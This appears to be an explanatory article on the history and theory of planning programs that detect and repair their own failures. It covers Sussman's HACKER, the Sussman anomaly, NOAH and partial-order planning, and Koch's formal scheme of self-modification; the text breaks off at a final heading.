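# Programs that detect and repair failures in their own planning, from HACKER to self-modifying agents

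## What it means for a program to monitor and repair its own reasoning

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from the present situation to a desired one. The method that produces the plan is called the planning procedure, or planner. Plans often fail, as when a delivery robot meets a locked door or a piece of code crashes on its first run. Many programs then stop or try again by the same method. A few look for the step or assumption at fault and change themselves so that the same failure does not happen again.

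Attempts to build such programs go back to the early 1970s, when Gerald Sussman wrote HACKER, a program that debugged its own plans, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The latest such programs are agents that run on large language models, and some rewrite their own code. The field takes much of its vocabulary from psychology, where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

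To repair its planner, a program needs some information about how it reasoned as well as about what happened. A sound planner can produce a plan that fails because of an event nobody could have foreseen, and a faulty planner can produce a plan that works by luck. A program that looked only at outcomes would therefore sometimes change a sound planner or leave a faulty one unrepaired.

### The blocks world

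Much of the early work took place in the blocks world, a toy setting with a table, some blocks and a hand. Sussman (1973) described its "physics" in *Progress Report -- Teaching of Procedures*. The hand lifts one block at a time, cannot lift a block that has another on top, and can set a block down on another only where there is enough space.

Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, block C is on A, and the program's goal, the state it has to bring about, is to have A on B. The action "put A on B" has preconditions, conditions that must hold before the action can go ahead (Sussman called them "prerequisites"). A must have a clear top, and B must have room. C is in the way, so the program takes on the subgoal of clearing A's top. A subgoal is a state worth reaching only because it makes the goal reachable. The finished plan is to move C to the table, then put A on B.

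The blocks world suits research on failure because the causes of its failures are easy to identify. In Sussman's version, an illegal move returns an error message that names the unmet precondition. This message is an example of a failure signal, an event that indicates to a system that something went wrong. Outside the blocks world, failure signals seldom include the cause.

### Object level and meta level

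Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described the same arrangement in human memory, and their description has proved useful outside psychology. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits cognition into two levels. The object level does the basic work, such as recalling a name, and the meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level, which updates this model. Control is the flow of information down, which can start, continue, stop, or alter a process at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to the earpiece of a telephone and control to the mouthpiece. Control, like speaking into the mouthpiece, brings back no information, so a system that has control still needs monitoring.

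The meta level has a model of the object level, but not the reverse. Two department heads who discuss their departments do not qualify, because neither is above the other. The meta level must also be able to change the object level, so a spy who learns everything about a system but cannot change it does not qualify either.

Nelson and Narens use the running example of a student preparing for an exam. The student decides how well each item must be learned, studies it, judges how well they have learned it, and stops once the judgement reaches the target. That judgement may differ a good deal from what the student has actually learned. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio (1988), people told to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly later recalled 49% of the items. Overconfident monitoring would explain the result, but Nelson and Narens leave open whether motivation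 also played a part, and participants had only one period to study each item.

Nelson and Narens conclude that a person's report on their own mind is like a reading from an imperfect instrument. The report still matters because the person acts on it. Similarly, a program repairs a failed plan based on a hypothesis about why it failed, so the accuracy of that hypothesis limits how good the repair can be.

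Ackerman and Thompson (2017) extended the two levels from memory to reasoning and problem solving. For AI programs, Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, added a ground level below them, where the program acts in the world. At the object level the program reasons about those actions, and at the meta level it reasons about that reasoning. Moving a block belongs to the ground level, deciding which block to move to the object level, and asking why the reasoning behind that decision went wrong to the meta level.

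Much of the research that Cox and Raja review concerns control, especially how long a program should think. A planner that can always improve its current plan has to keep deciding whether further improvement is worth the delay. It can do this without knowing why its plans fail. Repair, however, depends on monitoring, especially monitoring that explains a failure. Cox and Raja describe monitoring as less well studied than control.

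### The cycle of repair

A full repair takes five steps: detect the failure, assign blame for it, make a change, test the change, and retain it. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent whose simple task illustrates all five. The agent tends a simulated garden on a ten-by-ten grid, where it must kill invasive plants with herbicide and keep the native ones alive. Its rule for spraying accounts only for the plant in the target square, but herbicide also kills plants in the neighbouring squares. When the agent sprays a weed, the native plant next to it dies.

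The agent detects a failure at each of two levels. At the object level, it expected a live plant and observes a dead one, a discrepancy it tries and fails to explain. The agent also has expectations about its own processing, which Cox and colleagues write as a triple of the mental state before a process, the process, and the mental state after it. If there is a discrepancy beforehand and the process is "explain", there should be an explanation afterwards. The lack of one is the second failure, and it triggers the meta level. If another gardener had been spraying nearby, the agent could have explained the death that way and would have had no reason to examine its own knowledge.

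To assign blame, the agent compares the record of its reasoning with a library of stored explanation patterns. The matching pattern lists three conditions: the agent sprayed, no other agent was near, and the agent's knowledge of spraying is incomplete. The third condition leads the agent to set a new goal of learning a better model of spraying. The agent can diagnose only failures that a stored pattern covers, and any other failure would leave it stuck at this step.

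To repair its model, the agent passes examples from its failed plans to a rule-learning algorithm. If the dead plant was directly north of the target, the algorithm produces a rule that spraying a square also kills any plant directly north of it, and the agent adds this effect to the model. A repair that fixes the failed case may not fix others. Here, the new rule accounts for the plant to the north, but herbicide also spreads in other directions, so the agent will kill more native plants before its model is complete.

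Testing is meant to answer the second question. The cleanest test uses held-out tasks, which played no part in proposing or selecting the change. Cox and colleagues compared their learning agent with one that simply carries out plans to remove every weed. They ran two experiments, each on 2,000 random gardens with one to twenty goals per garden, and the learning agent met more of its goals in both. Its lead shrank when the ratio of native to invasive plants changed from 75:25 to 60:40, because fewer native plants then stood next to weeds.

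That is decent evidence that the repairs were good, but weaker evidence for metacognition, because the rival agent could not learn at all. Cox and colleagues regard deliberate learning as itself metacognitive, so they call a comparison with a non-metacognitive learner "problematic". The agent was also still learning during the trials, so the gardens were not strictly held out. The researchers ran this test themselves. In its own cycle, the agent adds the revised rule to memory without a separate trial.

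Retention is that last step, saving the revised rule to memory so that every later plan that involves spraying uses it. Without retention, the agent would have repaired one plan and then killed the same kind of plant in the next garden. Retention also carries a risk, because saving a bad rule would have repeated the error in every later plan that used it.

### What a repair can change

The agent could respond to the dead plant with quite different repairs. It could change only the plan, leaving that particular weed standing in a similar situation. It could change the planning procedure, including the rules about actions that the procedure consults, as it did when it revised its model of spraying. Or it could change the criterion it uses to judge changes to itself.

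A goal determines what a plan should bring about, while the criterion (in recent agents, the evaluator) determines which changes to the planner are kept. If the garden agent kept only changes that increased the number of weeds killed, it would discard the correct rule about neighbouring squares, because that rule makes it spare some weeds. It would end up no better, even though it had assigned blame and made the repair correctly.

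Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, turns these distinctions into a formal scheme. He writes the organisation of a system at time $t$ as

$$\mathcal{O}_t = (\Phi_t, M_t, N_t),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the set of rules that govern what the system does, $M_t$ the mechanisms that can change those rules, and $N_t$ the criteria that select or judge the changes. The system then develops as

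$$(x_{t+1}, \mathcal{O}_{t+1}) = F(x_t, \mathcal{O}_t, W_t),$$

with $x_t$ for its momentary state and $W_t$ for the environment. In ordinary operation $x$ changes and $\mathcal{O}$ stays the same. A program that moves a block, or draws up a new plan by its old method, has not modified itself in this sense. Koch sorts the remaining cases by the deepest thing that changes.

| Regime | What changes | Koch's example from computing | Counterpart in the garden |
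|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing in the organisation | An automaton with a fixed transition table | The agent carries out a plan |
| Local | A low-level rule | A parameter update, if the optimiser is part of the system | The agent revises its rule for spraying |
| Structural | A control rule, or a mechanism that changes rules | A search over network structures, if the search is part of the system | The agent replaces the routine by which it learns rules |
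| Evaluative | The criterion for judging changes | No uncontroversial current example | The agent changes its standard for keeping a rule |

Behaviour alone may not show whether a change is local or structural. Koch proposes a transfer test, which examines how the system learns new tasks after the change. After a local change, the system acts differently but learns much as before, whereas a structural change should alter how it learns across several tasks.

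The depth of a change matters because a bad change to a local rule impairs one skill, while a bad change to the mechanism that revises rules can impair the system's capacity to detect and correct later mistakes. Changing the criterion used to judge modifications raises a further difficulty, which Koch calls the evaluative lock. Suppose a system replaces criterion $N_t$ with $N_{t+1}$. If $N_t$ approved the replacement, the new criterion is justified only by the old one. If some other criterion approved it, that criterion must be stated and defended in turn. Koch offers no solution, and concludes that any guarantee about self-modification holds only relative to something that stayed fixed during the judgement.

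### Whose change it is

Two entries in the table depend on the same condition, which is where the boundary of the system is drawn. Training changes a neural network's parameters by means of an optimiser, a separate procedure that adjusts them to reduce error. This is modification by an outside process if the system is only the network, but it can be called self-modification if the system includes the optimiser. Koch argues that neither description is wrong, but that a claim of self-modification has no definite content until the boundary is specified. Drawing a wider boundary changes which system the claim is about, but gives the network no new ability.

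In the garden example, the rule-learning algorithm is part of the agent, so the agent revised the rule itself. If a programmer had read the log and typed in the same rule, the agent would behave identically but would not have modified itself. Self-modification is harder to identify in language-model agents, which consist of a model and a scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around the model). An agent that rewrites its scaffold has modified itself, even if the model's parameters are unchanged.

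Koch separates the depth of a change from whether it is blind or reflexive. A change is blind if the system makes it without representing what it is changing. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, can adjust millions of parameters with no description of what any of them does. A change is reflexive if the system's representation of the rule or mechanism helps cause the change. The garden agent's revision seems reflexive, since the entry "knowledge of spraying is incomplete" leads it to revise its spraying rule rather than another. Depth and reflexivity vary independently, so a system could blindly alter the mechanism by which it learns.

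The causal condition matters because a program can print a fluent account of its mistake while something unrelated to the account determines the fix. Koch therefore does not accept a verbal report, or an engineer's ability to read the code, as proof of reflexive change. The test is to alter the program's representation of its reasoning and see whether the repair changes too.

### A loose word

Few researchers use "metacognition" this strictly. Cox and colleagues borrow the psychologist Ann Brown's description of it as "the many-headed monster of obscure parentage", and complain that some definitions are broad enough to include ordinary planning. Since 2023 the word has spread to research on language models, where some systems now check and correct their own plans. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey that literature in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition. Researchers often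 apply the word to any reflection on an output followed by a revision, which Liu, Gani and colleagues judge is often only loosely related to the psychological concept. Others mean a model's ability to judge its own competence, or to change strategy when the demands of a task change.

A language model that rereads its answer, finds an error and writes a better answer has changed its output but not the planning procedure that produced the error. Its parameters ordinarily stay the same, and unless the agent around it stores something, the next conversation starts from the same state. The correction may still be valuable, since it gives the user a correct answer.

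## HACKER, a program that debugged its own plans (1973–1975)

When a plan failed, Sussman's HACKER edited the procedure behind it and used the edited version the next time a similar problem came up. Sussman's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), presents HACKER as a problem solver whose performance improves with practice. American Elsevier published the work as a book, *A Computer Model of Skill Acquisition*, in 1975.

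Sussman wanted to build a program that could write programs. In a progress report from January 1973, when HACKER could write only elementary programs, he observed that programmers usually start with a program that almost does the job and work out what to change. Debugging is much the same, since a program written for a known problem misbehaves in some case and the programmer has to understand the bug and write a patch. Sussman therefore proposed to treat writing a new program as debugging an old one. He based this on introspection about his own programming, so HACKER could show that the method works but not that people learn this way.

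In the blocks world, planning and programming are nearly the same task, because a plan for stacking blocks is a short program whose instructions are moves, and a mistake in the plan is a bug. HACKER wrote its plans with variables, as in "get X on Y", so one procedure could work for any pair of blocks and one patch could correct many future plans.

### What HACKER started with

Sussman wrote HACKER in Conniver, a programming language in use at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and HACKER wrote its own procedures in the same language. It began with one very limited procedure for moving blocks. In plain words:

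```
To get X on Y:
    PUTON X Y
    [needs: X has a clear top; Y has space for X]
```

PUTON is the basic action that moves a block. HACKER takes it as given and never looks inside it.

The line in square brackets is a comment. Programmers usually write comments for other people, and the computer skips them, but HACKER reads its comments when something goes wrong. This comment lists what PUTON requires, but nothing in the procedure makes those conditions true, so the procedure works only when no block is in the way.

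In his thesis, Sussman calls the collection of procedures like this one the Answer Library. The library indexes each procedure by a description of the type of problem it solves. Given a problem, HACKER first looks for a procedure whose description fits. If it finds none, it writes one from more general knowledge. It may then generalise the new procedure and add it to the library, so that it can later look up the solution instead of programming and debugging it again.

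Sussman separated HACKER's general knowledge into facts about the domain and programming tricks. The facts include the definition of a clear top (no block is on it) and the rule that a block is off one thing if it is on another. The tricks are not specific to blocks. One trick, for any goal made of several conditions, is to achieve each condition in turn and guard it while working on the rest. Sussman hoped that a small number of tricks, perhaps 50, would cover almost all programming knowledge, so that a new domain would need only new facts.

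Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the laboratory, gave a reason for this separation in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973), a funding proposal to the US Department of Defense's research agency. They start with the advice that if there is no room on a block, a program should rearrange what is already there and try again. The same advice works for computer memory, where moving scattered pieces of data together makes room for a new piece. A program that stored the advice as a fact about blocks would have to learn it again for memory.

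HACKER also keeps two records while a procedure runs. The first, called protection, marks conditions that HACKER has already achieved and must not undo while it pursues other goals. An action that would break a protected condition produces an error message, and the procedure that set up the protection removes it when it finishes. The second is a history of execution that records which procedure call made each block move, so HACKER can later trace the move back to the goal that called for it.

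### Writing the missing steps

In the earlier problem, HACKER has to get A on B when C is on A. It finds its one procedure and runs it. PUTON returns an error message for an unsatisfied prerequisite, which is that C should not be on A.

HACKER traces back from the failed call and checks whether the "needs" comment is true. It is false, because A does not have a clear top. The fault is therefore in the procedure, which relied on a condition that it did nothing to achieve. HACKER applies its trick for goals with several conditions and writes the missing code:

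```
To get X on Y:
    [purpose: set up for PUTON X Y]
        achieve "X has a clear top"; protect it
        achieve "Y has space for X"; protect it
        lift both protections
    PUTON X Y
```

The error message concerned only the block on A, but the patch also makes space on B, because HACKER wrote code for everything in the comment. HACKER also added a comment explaining why the new lines exist, for use in later debugging.

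HACKER then resumes from the first new line and immediately runs into trouble. It has no procedure for giving a block a clear top, so it writes one by rewriting the goal until it reaches something it can already do:

1. By definition, A has a clear top if no block is on A.
2. To make it true that nothing has some property, go through everything that has it and remove the property from each. So, for each block on A, get that block off A.
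3. A block is off A if it is on something other than A.
4. To make it true that a block is on *something* suitable, choose a possible place and put the block there.

Only C is on A, and HACKER chooses to put it on the table. The original procedure can achieve this remaining goal. The definition of a clear top and the fact about being off a block are specific to the blocks world, but the tricks for "nothing" and "something" would work equally well in a program that managed files.

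The repair also works on taller towers. Suppose D sits on C and C sits on A. To clear A, HACKER has to move C, and the patched procedure for moving a block now clears that block's top first, so it moves D before C. Because the moving and clearing procedures call each other, they can take apart a tower of any height from the top down. Sussman described the clearing routine as "completely general", but he based this on the form of the code. HACKER had tested the routine only on the case that prompted the repair.

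HACKER's design meets Koch's test for reflexive change because a different comment would lead to a different repair. If the comment left out the need for a clear top, HACKER would not find the unmet requirement that caused the failure. If the comment listed an unnecessary requirement, HACKER would write code to meet that too. Sussman wrote the comments on the first procedure himself, so HACKER began with a correct account of what its basic action needed.

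### Choosing between possible causes

When a block's top is not clear, the problem has one meaning and one remedy, but a surface may lack space for several reasons. Sussman gave HACKER two possibilities. The surface may be cluttered, holding objects that have no reason to be there, or haphazard, with its objects badly placed.

HACKER uses protection to decide whether an object needs to stay where it is, because a procedure that needed it there would have protected that condition. Suppose C is on B and leaves no room for A. HACKER checks whether B is cluttered, finds that C's position is unprotected, and identifies clutter as the problem. It then writes code that removes unprotected objects from a surface.

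Since this diagnosis is only a guess, HACKER labels the new code as a strategy, which may fail and may need other strategies alongside it. A strategy also stops as soon as it has done enough. If A and B are both on C and the goal is to put D on C, HACKER removes A, checks whether D now fits, and leaves B in place if it does.

### Reordering the tower

Missing steps are fairly easy to find because the error message names the condition that failed. The problem is harder when every step is reasonable but the steps are in the wrong order. Sussman's example is a tower with A on B and B on C. When he wrote the progress report, he had "not yet coded" the debugging knowledge for this case, so what follows was still a design.

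HACKER has no procedure for building towers, but it has a definition: X on Y, and Y on Z. Its trick for goals with several conditions gives:

```
To build a tower of X on Y on Z:
    achieve "X on Y"; protect it
    achieve "Y on Z"; protect it
    lift both protections
```

The first line puts A on B. The second line has to pick up B, which the hand can lift only if nothing is on top of it, so HACKER tries to move A to the table. Since A on B is now protected, PUTON returns a protection violation error.

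HACKER last tried to move A to the table, but the fault lies elsewhere. To find it, HACKER searches the stack, the list of procedure calls that have started but not finished. It begins with the failed move and goes up towards the user's original request, checking at each level whether a different choice would have avoided the violation.

- Putting A somewhere else would not help. Any way of taking A off B breaks the same protection.
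- The goal one level up was to clear the top of B. A clear top means that nothing is on B, so this goal contradicts the protection.
- HACKER was clearing B in order to move it onto C. That move also requires space on C, but making the space first would not help, because B would still need a clear top.
- B therefore cannot go onto C while A on B is protected, and the tower requires B on C.
- The next level up is the tower procedure itself. The protection did not exist when this procedure began. Its own first line created the protection, so here HACKER has something it can change.

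HACKER moves the line that conflicted with the protection ahead of the line that created the protection. The corrected procedure puts B on C, then A on B.

Sussman compares this with Planner, an earlier programming language that responds to failure by backing up and trying the next alternative. A Planner program would have tried to make space on C before clearing B, and failed again. HACKER rules out that alternative by reasoning about what the goals mean. It also finishes with a corrected procedure, while simple backtracking would leave the faulty one for the next tower.

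### When a successful plan is still faulty

A program that repairs procedures should also detect when a faulty one succeeds by chance. In Sussman's example, A, B and C start on the table, and the goal is to put A and B side by side on C. HACKER puts A in the middle of C, the default position because it is the most stable, which leaves no room for B. The strategy for clutter cannot remove A, because A's position is now protected, so HACKER checks the other possible cause and finds that A is badly placed. It writes a second strategy that pushes A towards the edge of C, making room for B.

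The plan has reached its goal, but it moved block A twice in a row. Sussman reasoned that the first move should have put the block in the right place, so he designed HACKER to detect double moves. When one occurs, HACKER records it, lets the plan finish, and then investigates.

The execution history shows that the goal of getting A on C caused the first move, and that the packing step caused the second and left A in a good position. HACKER therefore edits the earlier goal so that A goes straight to the edge of C.

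Sussman argued that this is "not just a matter of efficiency". Suppose the goal also includes D on A and E on B. If HACKER puts A in the middle of C and then D on A, it has to push a small tower to make room for B. Putting A in the middle wasted only one move in the easy problem, but it could make HACKER fail at the harder one. Sussman conceded that a different order of goals would avoid the trouble here, but he expected it to return once HACKER began to handle whole towers as single objects.

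Inefficiency can therefore be a failure signal, which lets HACKER criticise a procedure that has just succeeded. The signal is narrow, though. A plan that moved A, then B, then A again for no good reason would not trigger it, because the two moves of A are not consecutive.

### Kinds of bug, and critics that look for them

Levitin (1985), in *Toward a Richer Language for Describing Software Errors*, summarizes HACKER as solving problems by "debugging almost-right plans". The program assumes that a simple plan will work until there is evidence against it, and then looks for what makes this problem different. The failure is useful because it reveals an interaction between goals that the simple plan left out. Sussman titled a 1974 paper *The Virtuous Nature of Bugs*, but not everyone in computing thought bugs were worth studying for their own sake. Levitin also quotes the computer scientist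 Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted his colleagues to have the courage to call a bug an error, and MIT course notes that told students to be embarrassed by their bugs.

What HACKER learns from a bug depends on how generally it describes the bug. Minsky and Papert give an example in which a program must put a blue block on a green block that has a pyramid on it. The program clears the green block by moving the pyramid onto the blue block, which it then cannot lift. Advising the program not to put things on a block it is about to move would prevent this failure, but that advice applies only to blocks.

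Sussman traced the fault to the program's structure, which let work on a subgoal destroy a condition that the larger goal needed. Minsky and Papert's advice for avoiding this is to "protect all known necessary conditions for the super-goal before examining a sub-goal". The code HACKER wrote in its first repair already follows this advice, since it protects the clear top of the block to be moved before making space at the destination.

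The worked cases from 1973 fall into four kinds when described in this way:

| Bug in the program | Case in the blocks world | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An action needs a condition that no step achieves | C is on A when PUTON tries to move A | Add steps that achieve the condition |
| Work on one goal would undo another goal already achieved | A is on B before B goes onto C | Put the offending step first |
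| Work on a subgoal destroys a condition that the larger goal needs | The pyramid goes onto the blue block | Protect the condition before starting on the subgoal |
| One step leaves an object where the next step has to correct it | A goes to the middle of C and then to the edge | Give the first step the better position |

A short list of common bugs can be useful even though programs can fail in endless ways. Minsky and Papert make this argument about infinite loops, which Ira Goldstein, another student at the laboratory, was studying. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but many accidental loops have simple causes, such as a procedure that calls itself with no rule for stopping. A program with a list of common causes could catch many of these loops. A list of common planning bugs could be useful for the same reason.

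The repaired tower procedure shows why HACKER needed a way to use such knowledge before a failure. The repair works for any three-block tower. But a four-block tower is a different type of problem, so HACKER would write a new procedure using the same trick, put the goals in the order given and make the same mistake again.

HACKER deals with this by creating critics, pieces of code that inspect a plan for a known type of bug and propose a correction. According to Levitin, once HACKER has found that the goals of the tower interfere with each other, it creates a critic that checks later problems for the same kind of interference. HACKER can then avoid the failure instead of repairing it. It has no critic for a type of bug until that bug has occurred once, so it improves only as fast as its problems expose new types of bug.

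Levitin's account of the tower, written twelve years later, differs from Sussman's in one detail. Levitin describes the failure signal as a wasted move, in which HACKER puts A on B and then takes it off again. In the progress report, protection blocks the second move before it happens. In both accounts, the diagnosis is that the two goals interfere if HACKER takes them in the given order.

Mark Miller, a graduate student at MIT, rejected the idea that a complete set of critics might prevent all bugs and make debugging unnecessary. In *The Evolution of Procedural Knowledge*, Miller (1975) argues that some bugs are so rare, and take so much work to check for, that it is better to let them happen and debug them afterwards. He imagines a large system in which one routine relies on a variable that another routine has set. Years later, somebody inserts a third routine between them that happens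 to use the same variable name, and the value is lost. Checking every name in the system before every edit could catch this, but for most programs the effort would outweigh the benefit.

Miller adds that the calculation may give a different result for a hospital monitor or an air-traffic control system, where one failure can do serious harm. HACKER could safely learn nearly everything by failing because an illegal move in the blocks world did no damage.

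### What stayed fixed

The interaction repairs had been implemented by January 1975, when Miller described HACKER as a program that repairs bugs caused by interacting subgoals. HACKER used its comments about the purpose of each step and a thorough record of the computation, by then called the "chrontext". Miller worked in the same laboratory, so he was well placed to know what the program did, but he does not report how often the repairs worked on new problems.

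Miller calls HACKER's method process-driven debugging, because it starts from the state of the program when an error interrupts it. The event that triggers a repair can be an illegal move, a broken protection or a double move. He contrasts this with Goldstein's MYCROFT, which debugged simple drawing programs by comparing what they drew with a description of the intended picture. MYCROFT could therefore detect a failure in which a program ran without an illegal step but drew the wrong picture.

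Miller also identified a bug that HACKER itself introduced when it generalised a procedure, because it sometimes replaced too many constants with variables. Miller illustrates this with a child's program that draws a triangle by going forward 120 steps and turning 120 degrees, three times. The child wants triangles of other sizes and replaces every 120 with X, although the distance and the angle are equal only by coincidence. The new program still works when X is 120, but when X is 100 it turns through the wrong angle and the triangle does not close.

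HACKER could repair some of the bugs caused by its own generalising. But Miller points out that it did not use knowledge of *why* those bugs were there. It corrected the faulty procedure but left the generalising method unchanged, so the method could produce the same sort of bug in the next procedure. Miller proposed that a debugger should keep successive versions of a program, because a recent edit is a good place to look for the source of a new bug. In the triangle example, a debugger could use that history to find the step that replaced both numbers with X.

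HACKER could therefore change its library of procedures and its collection of critics. New critics changed how it planned by affecting which plans it ran and the order in which it worked on goals. The debugger that traced errors and wrote patches stayed the same, as did the programming tricks and the check for double moves. In Koch's scheme, HACKER changed its rules but not the mechanism that changed them. Practice would not correct the debugger if it assigned blame wrongly.

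Sussman also designed HACKER to assume that goals are independent until something shows otherwise, and to work on them one at a time. When two goals interfere, as they do in the tower, it looks for a better order. This fails when no suitable order exists, as in the three-block problem now called the Sussman anomaly.

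## The three-block problem that exposed HACKER's assumption (1973–1977)

In the Sussman anomaly, blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. HACKER's repaired tower procedure puts B on C, then A on B. This would work if all three blocks started on the table, but it fails when C starts on A.

The shortest solution has three moves. C goes to the table, B goes onto C, and A goes onto B. A program that works on one goal at a time misses this solution. Suppose it reaches each goal by the shortest route, and simply achieves a goal again if it has undone it in the meantime. Its moves then depend on which goal comes first:

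| Move | Shortest plan | "A on B" first | "B on C" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | C to the table | B onto C |
| 2 | B onto C | A onto B | B to the table |
| 3 | A onto B | A to the table | C to the table |
| 4 | | B onto C | A onto B |
| 5 | | A onto B | A to the table |
| 6 | | | B onto C |
| 7 | | | A onto B |

A program that starts with "A on B" reaches that goal in two moves, but then the hand cannot lift B until A comes off again. If the program starts with "B on C" instead, it needs only one move, but that move leaves A under two blocks, and the program has to take B off C to get at A.

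Swapping the goals cannot help, because both orders fail. In the shortest plan, the first and last moves serve "A on B" and the middle move serves "B on C". C has to come off A before B goes onto C, and B has to be on C before A goes onto B. The program therefore has to interrupt its work on "A on B" to achieve "B on C".

The trouble comes from the linear assumption, which is that a program can solve its goals separately and then carry out the solutions one after the other. The problem is named after Sussman because it came out of the work on HACKER, but Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003) credits Allen Brown with finding it while experimenting with the program.

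Goldstein (1975), in *Bargaining Between Goals*, deliberately used the assumption to design a program that schedules a person's week. The program considers each constraint independently, makes a simplified linear plan, and then debugs the conflicts. If two appointments fall at the same hour, moving one of them may be enough to fix the plan. The three-block problem is harder because a planner has to split up the steps for one goal.

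### Why HACKER could not debug its way out

HACKER could detect that something was wrong. Under the rules Sussman set out in 1973, it would put A on B, protect that condition, and get a protection violation when it tried to clear B. Sussman named this type of bug "Prerequisite Clobbers Brother Goal". Brother goals are parts of the same larger goal, and here clearing B, a prerequisite of "B on C", destroys "A on B".

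HACKER's remedy is to reverse the order of the goals. It would then put B on C, protect that, and try to clear A. To clear A it has to lift C, which means moving B, and this violates the new protection. HACKER makes the same diagnosis as before and applies the same remedy, which restores the original order.

A critic would not help either. Goldstein and Miller (1976), in *Structured Planning and Debugging, A Linguistic Theory of Design*, describe the critic for towers as checking for goals of the form "X on Y and Y on Z" and putting "Y on Z" first. The goals have this form wherever C starts, so the critic cannot distinguish the anomaly from an ordinary tower. In the anomaly, it would choose the order that takes seven moves over the one that takes five.

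The language in which HACKER wrote its procedures was not the obstacle. This procedure solves the problem:

```
achieve "A has a clear top"; protect it
achieve "B on C"; protect it
achieve "A on B"
```

When an action lacked a prerequisite, HACKER added the missing steps just before that action, inside the procedure for that goal. When two goals conflicted, it moved a whole goal. Neither repair could move a prerequisite out of one goal's procedure and ahead of another goal, so HACKER could not put the plan's first step where it needed to be.

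The assumption was built into Sussman's programming trick for goals with several conditions. HACKER debugged the procedures this trick produced but never the trick itself, so it wrote every new procedure under the same assumption.

In a passage of his thesis that Goldstein and Miller quote, Sussman calls the part of HACKER that classifies bugs "an ad hoc program" and says that its knowledge is difficult to separate out and extend.

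### Changing a plan from the inside

Richard Waldinger's answer, in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (1981, first published in 1977), was to make a plan for one goal, then modify it until it achieved the other as well.

To achieve "A on B", the plan moves C to the table and then A onto B. The plan must also make "B on C" true at the end. Moving B onto C as the last step fails because A is already on B. One step earlier, B and C are both clear, and putting B on C does not prevent putting A on B afterwards. Inserting the move there gives the three-move solution.

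The strategy also works if the program starts with the other goal, "B on C", whose plan is a single move. Before the program can then put A on B, A must have a clear top. Putting B on C doesn't clear A, so A must be clear before that move, and the program inserts "C to the table" at the start. This method of carrying a condition backwards through a plan, to find where the program can achieve it, became known as goal regression. Because the program keeps changing earlier parts of the plan, it cannot rely on a fixed record of the world at each step. Waldinger therefore introduced a "skeleton model", a representation of the changing world that can accommodate such insertions.

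Austin Tate's INTERPLAN, written at Edinburgh, also kept its plans in sequence. It used "ticklists", tables of which goals held at each stage, to detect when work on one goal had undone another. It could then reorder subgoals as well as goals. In the anomaly, this means achieving "A has a clear top", a subgoal of "A on B", before "B on C". In *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN*, Tate (1983) traced another family of planners, which do not have to put their steps in a single sequence, to Earl Sacerdoti's program NOAH.

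### NOAH leaves the order open

Waldinger's method and INTERPLAN both choose an order and then correct it. Sacerdoti, at the research institute SRI in California, questioned why the planner should choose an order so early. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) pointed out that a plan need not be a sequence, though people usually write it as one because they carry it out one step at a time. Sacerdoti represented a plan as a partial ordering, in which some steps must come before others and the rest of the order is left open, and called the data structure a procedural net.

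Sacerdoti built NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies) around this idea. It was part of the Computer Based Consultant, a system to guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. As Tate (1976) describes it, the apprentice could say whether he could do a step. If not, the planner broke it into smaller steps and checked that the whole plan would still work, which sometimes meant reordering part of it.

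NOAH alternates between expanding every step of a plan into more detailed steps and running critics that check the result. Sacerdoti wrote these critics in advance, unlike HACKER's. One critic, Resolve Conflicts, uses a table of all the steps' effects to look for a step that would destroy a condition that a step on another branch needs.

With the three blocks of the anomaly, NOAH proceeds as follows:

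1. The plan begins as a single step: achieve "A on B" and "B on C".
2. NOAH splits this into two branches, one for each goal, with no order between them.
3. It expands both branches. The first becomes "clear A and clear B, then put A on B". The second becomes "clear B and clear C, then put B on C". Resolve Conflicts finds that putting A on B would leave B without a clear top, which the second branch needs in order to lift B. It therefore places "put B on C" before "put A on B". Another critic removes the duplicate "clear B".
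4. NOAH expands "clear A" into moving C to the table. B and C are clear already, so the other clearing steps need no action. (Sacerdoti called such steps phantom nodes, and kept them in the plan in case something made them untrue.) Moving C requires C to have a clear top, and putting B on C would take that away. Resolve Conflicts therefore places the move of C before "put B on C".

Only one order is now left: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. NOAH has found the shortest plan without trying a wrong one. At step 3, it finds the same conflict that HACKER did and imposes the same order, with B going onto C before A goes onto B. The programs differ at step 4, where NOAH can order the move of C separately, while HACKER kept it as part of achieving "A on B".

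Later researchers made the idea more exact under the name partial-order planning. A plan consists of a set of steps, an ordering $\prec$ between some of them, and a set of causal links. The causal link

$$s_i \xrightarrow{\;c\;} s_j$$

records that step $s_i$ makes condition $c$ true and that step $s_j$ needs it. A third step $s_k$ threatens the link if it would make $c$ false and the ordering lets it fall between the two. The planner removes the threat by adding either $s_k \prec s_i$ or $s_j \prec s_k$. In the anomaly, C has a clear top from the start and the move of C needs that condition, so "put B on C" is a threat. It cannot come before the start, which leaves only the position after the move of C.

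A causal link serves much the same purpose as HACKER's protection, since both mark a condition that must hold until a later step has used it. HACKER detected a violation while running a procedure, whereas a partial-order planner detects the threat while it is still building the plan. This earlier detection requires more bookkeeping each time the planner adds a step.

Leaving steps unordered was also useful outside the blocks world. In *Generating Project Networks*, Tate (1977) wanted a planner to produce the charts that engineers use to schedule large projects. Most earlier planners put every job in a single sequence, and any unnecessary ordering limits what the scheduler can do. Tate's NONLIN therefore built on Sacerdoti's approach.

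### Checking a drawing against its model

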